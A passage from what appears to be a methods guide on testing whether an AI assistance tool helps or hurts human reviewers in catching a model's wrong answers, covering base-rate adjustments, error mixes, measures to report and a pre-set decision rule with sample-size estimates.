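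Simple reweighting assumes that reviewers would accept and reject at the same rates if errors were rarer. If their sensitivity stays the same but their thresholds shift by half a standard deviation towards accepting, error detection falls to about 40% without the tool and 31% with it. The gap between the groups is still about nine points, but both let through a much larger share of errors than in the study.

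The firm can check for such a shift by running smaller groups at the real 10% error rate. These groups would judge too few wrong answers to measure the error detection rate precisely, but plenty of right ones. If they accept 91% of right answers instead of 80%, their threshold has probably moved, and the firm can use the signal detection formulas to estimate the error detection rate. This works only if sensitivity stays the same when errors are rare, as it did on average in visual search. The firm should run the check with and without the tool, in case the tool changes how people respond to rare errors.

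The mix of errors in the study should also match the mix in real use. Suppose the tool raises detection of obvious errors from 70% to 80% and lowers detection of subtle ones from 50% to 30%. If the study contains equal numbers of each, overall detection falls from 60% to 55%. If four fifths of real errors are subtle, overall detection in real use falls from 54% to 40%.

Nobody knows the exact mix of real errors, because the records leave out the ones reviewers miss. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on planted errors, suggests dividing the number of errors found in each category by the share of that category that reviewers usually catch. If reviewers find ten errors of a kind they catch 10% of the time, there were probably about 100. The estimate is only as accurate as the catch rate, which comes from planted errors that may be easier or harder to catch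 than real ones.

### What to report

Researchers should report each of these measures for every arm, with an interval that allows for clustering. In the evaluator-alone arm, some measures will need the adjustment described above.

| Measure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance and error detection rates | whether the tool lets more errors through while accuracy rises | a few wrong outputs can produce a large change by chance |
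| Sensitivity and threshold | whether judgement changed, or only readiness to accept | the results depend on the assumed spread of impressions, and unread answers can look like poor judgement |
| Wrong outputs among those accepted | how many errors reach the people who use the answers | the share changes with the error base rate, so a better model can hide a worse reviewer |
| Confidence when the output is wrong | whether people accept errors with less doubt | if researchers include only accepted errors, each arm's average covers a different set |
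| Cost-weighted loss | whether the extra errors outweigh the benefits | the answer depends on costs that somebody has to estimate |
| Results by severity of error | whether the extra missed errors are the dangerous ones | small groups give noisy results, and graders who know the outcome may change the categories |

For the cost-weighted loss, Lijo proposes a break-even cost that also counts the time a tool saves. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. The auditor who counts the errors should not know which display the reviewer used.

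The severity of planted errors needs planning before the study begins. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted four errors in each scientific paper and made each one subtle, clear or blatant, independently of the others. This let the researchers check whether a blatant error distracted AI reviewers from a subtle one nearby. It did not seem to, since detection was 47% when the worst neighbouring error was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. However, every altered paper contained four errors, so the study could not show whether reviewers would treat a single error differently. The firm could avoid this uncertainty by planting at most one error in each answer.

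A combined detection rate can also hide differences in how often evaluators catch equally serious kinds of error. Experts in the EduPanel study caught 51% of planted false positives but 40% of planted false negatives, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A tool that improved only the detection of false positives might still be a poor choice for a firm that worries mostly about false negatives.

### A decision rule fixed in advance

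Before collecting data, the firm should write down the largest fall in error detection it would tolerate. It can derive this limit by rearranging the break-even ratio:

tolerable fall = p × expected gain in correct acceptance / [(1 − p) × cost ratio]

Here p is the model's accuracy, and the cost ratio is the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a false rejection. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the firm expects the tool to raise correct acceptance by ten points. Suppose also that a missed error takes 18 hours to fix and a false rejection wastes one hour. The tolerable fall in correct rejection is then 0.9 × 10 / (0.1 × 18), or five points. A firm that also has a legal duty to catch errors might set a stricter limit.

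The firm then compares the limit with the 95% confidence interval for the change from the output-only arm to the real-tool arm. The tool passes if the whole interval is above −5 points and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes −5 points, the result is inconclusive, and the firm should either collect more data under a plan it fixed beforehand or leave the tool out.

Under this rule, the firm cannot treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety. In the used-car experiment, error detection did not differ significantly between groups, but the interval for the fullest display included a drop of as much as 17 points, so that display would have failed a five-point limit.

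Lukassen and colleagues took a similar precaution with their null results. They defined a range of effects small enough to ignore, equivalent to about five percentage points either way, and calculated the probability that the true effect lay within it. In a task where judges estimated the size of forecasting errors, accuracy did not differ significantly between the fullest display and the most basic one. But the probability that the true effect was small enough to ignore was only 34.8%, so the experiment could not rule out a larger effect.

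A stricter limit requires a larger study. If the tool has no effect and reviewers catch 60% of errors, the firm needs about 1,500 judgements of wrong answers per arm for an 80% chance of passing with a five-point limit, compared with about 380 for a ten-point limit, even before allowing for clustering. A firm that cannot afford the larger study should not relax the limit, because the costs that justified it have not changed.

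At the real error rate, the cost-weighted loss with the tool should also be lower than with the output alone and lower than under the always-accept policy. If the firm wants to attribute the benefit to the tool's information, the real tool must also beat the placebo. The firm should set a separate, smaller limit for serious errors, so that a tool cannot pass by helping reviewers catch typos while they miss wrong tax advice.
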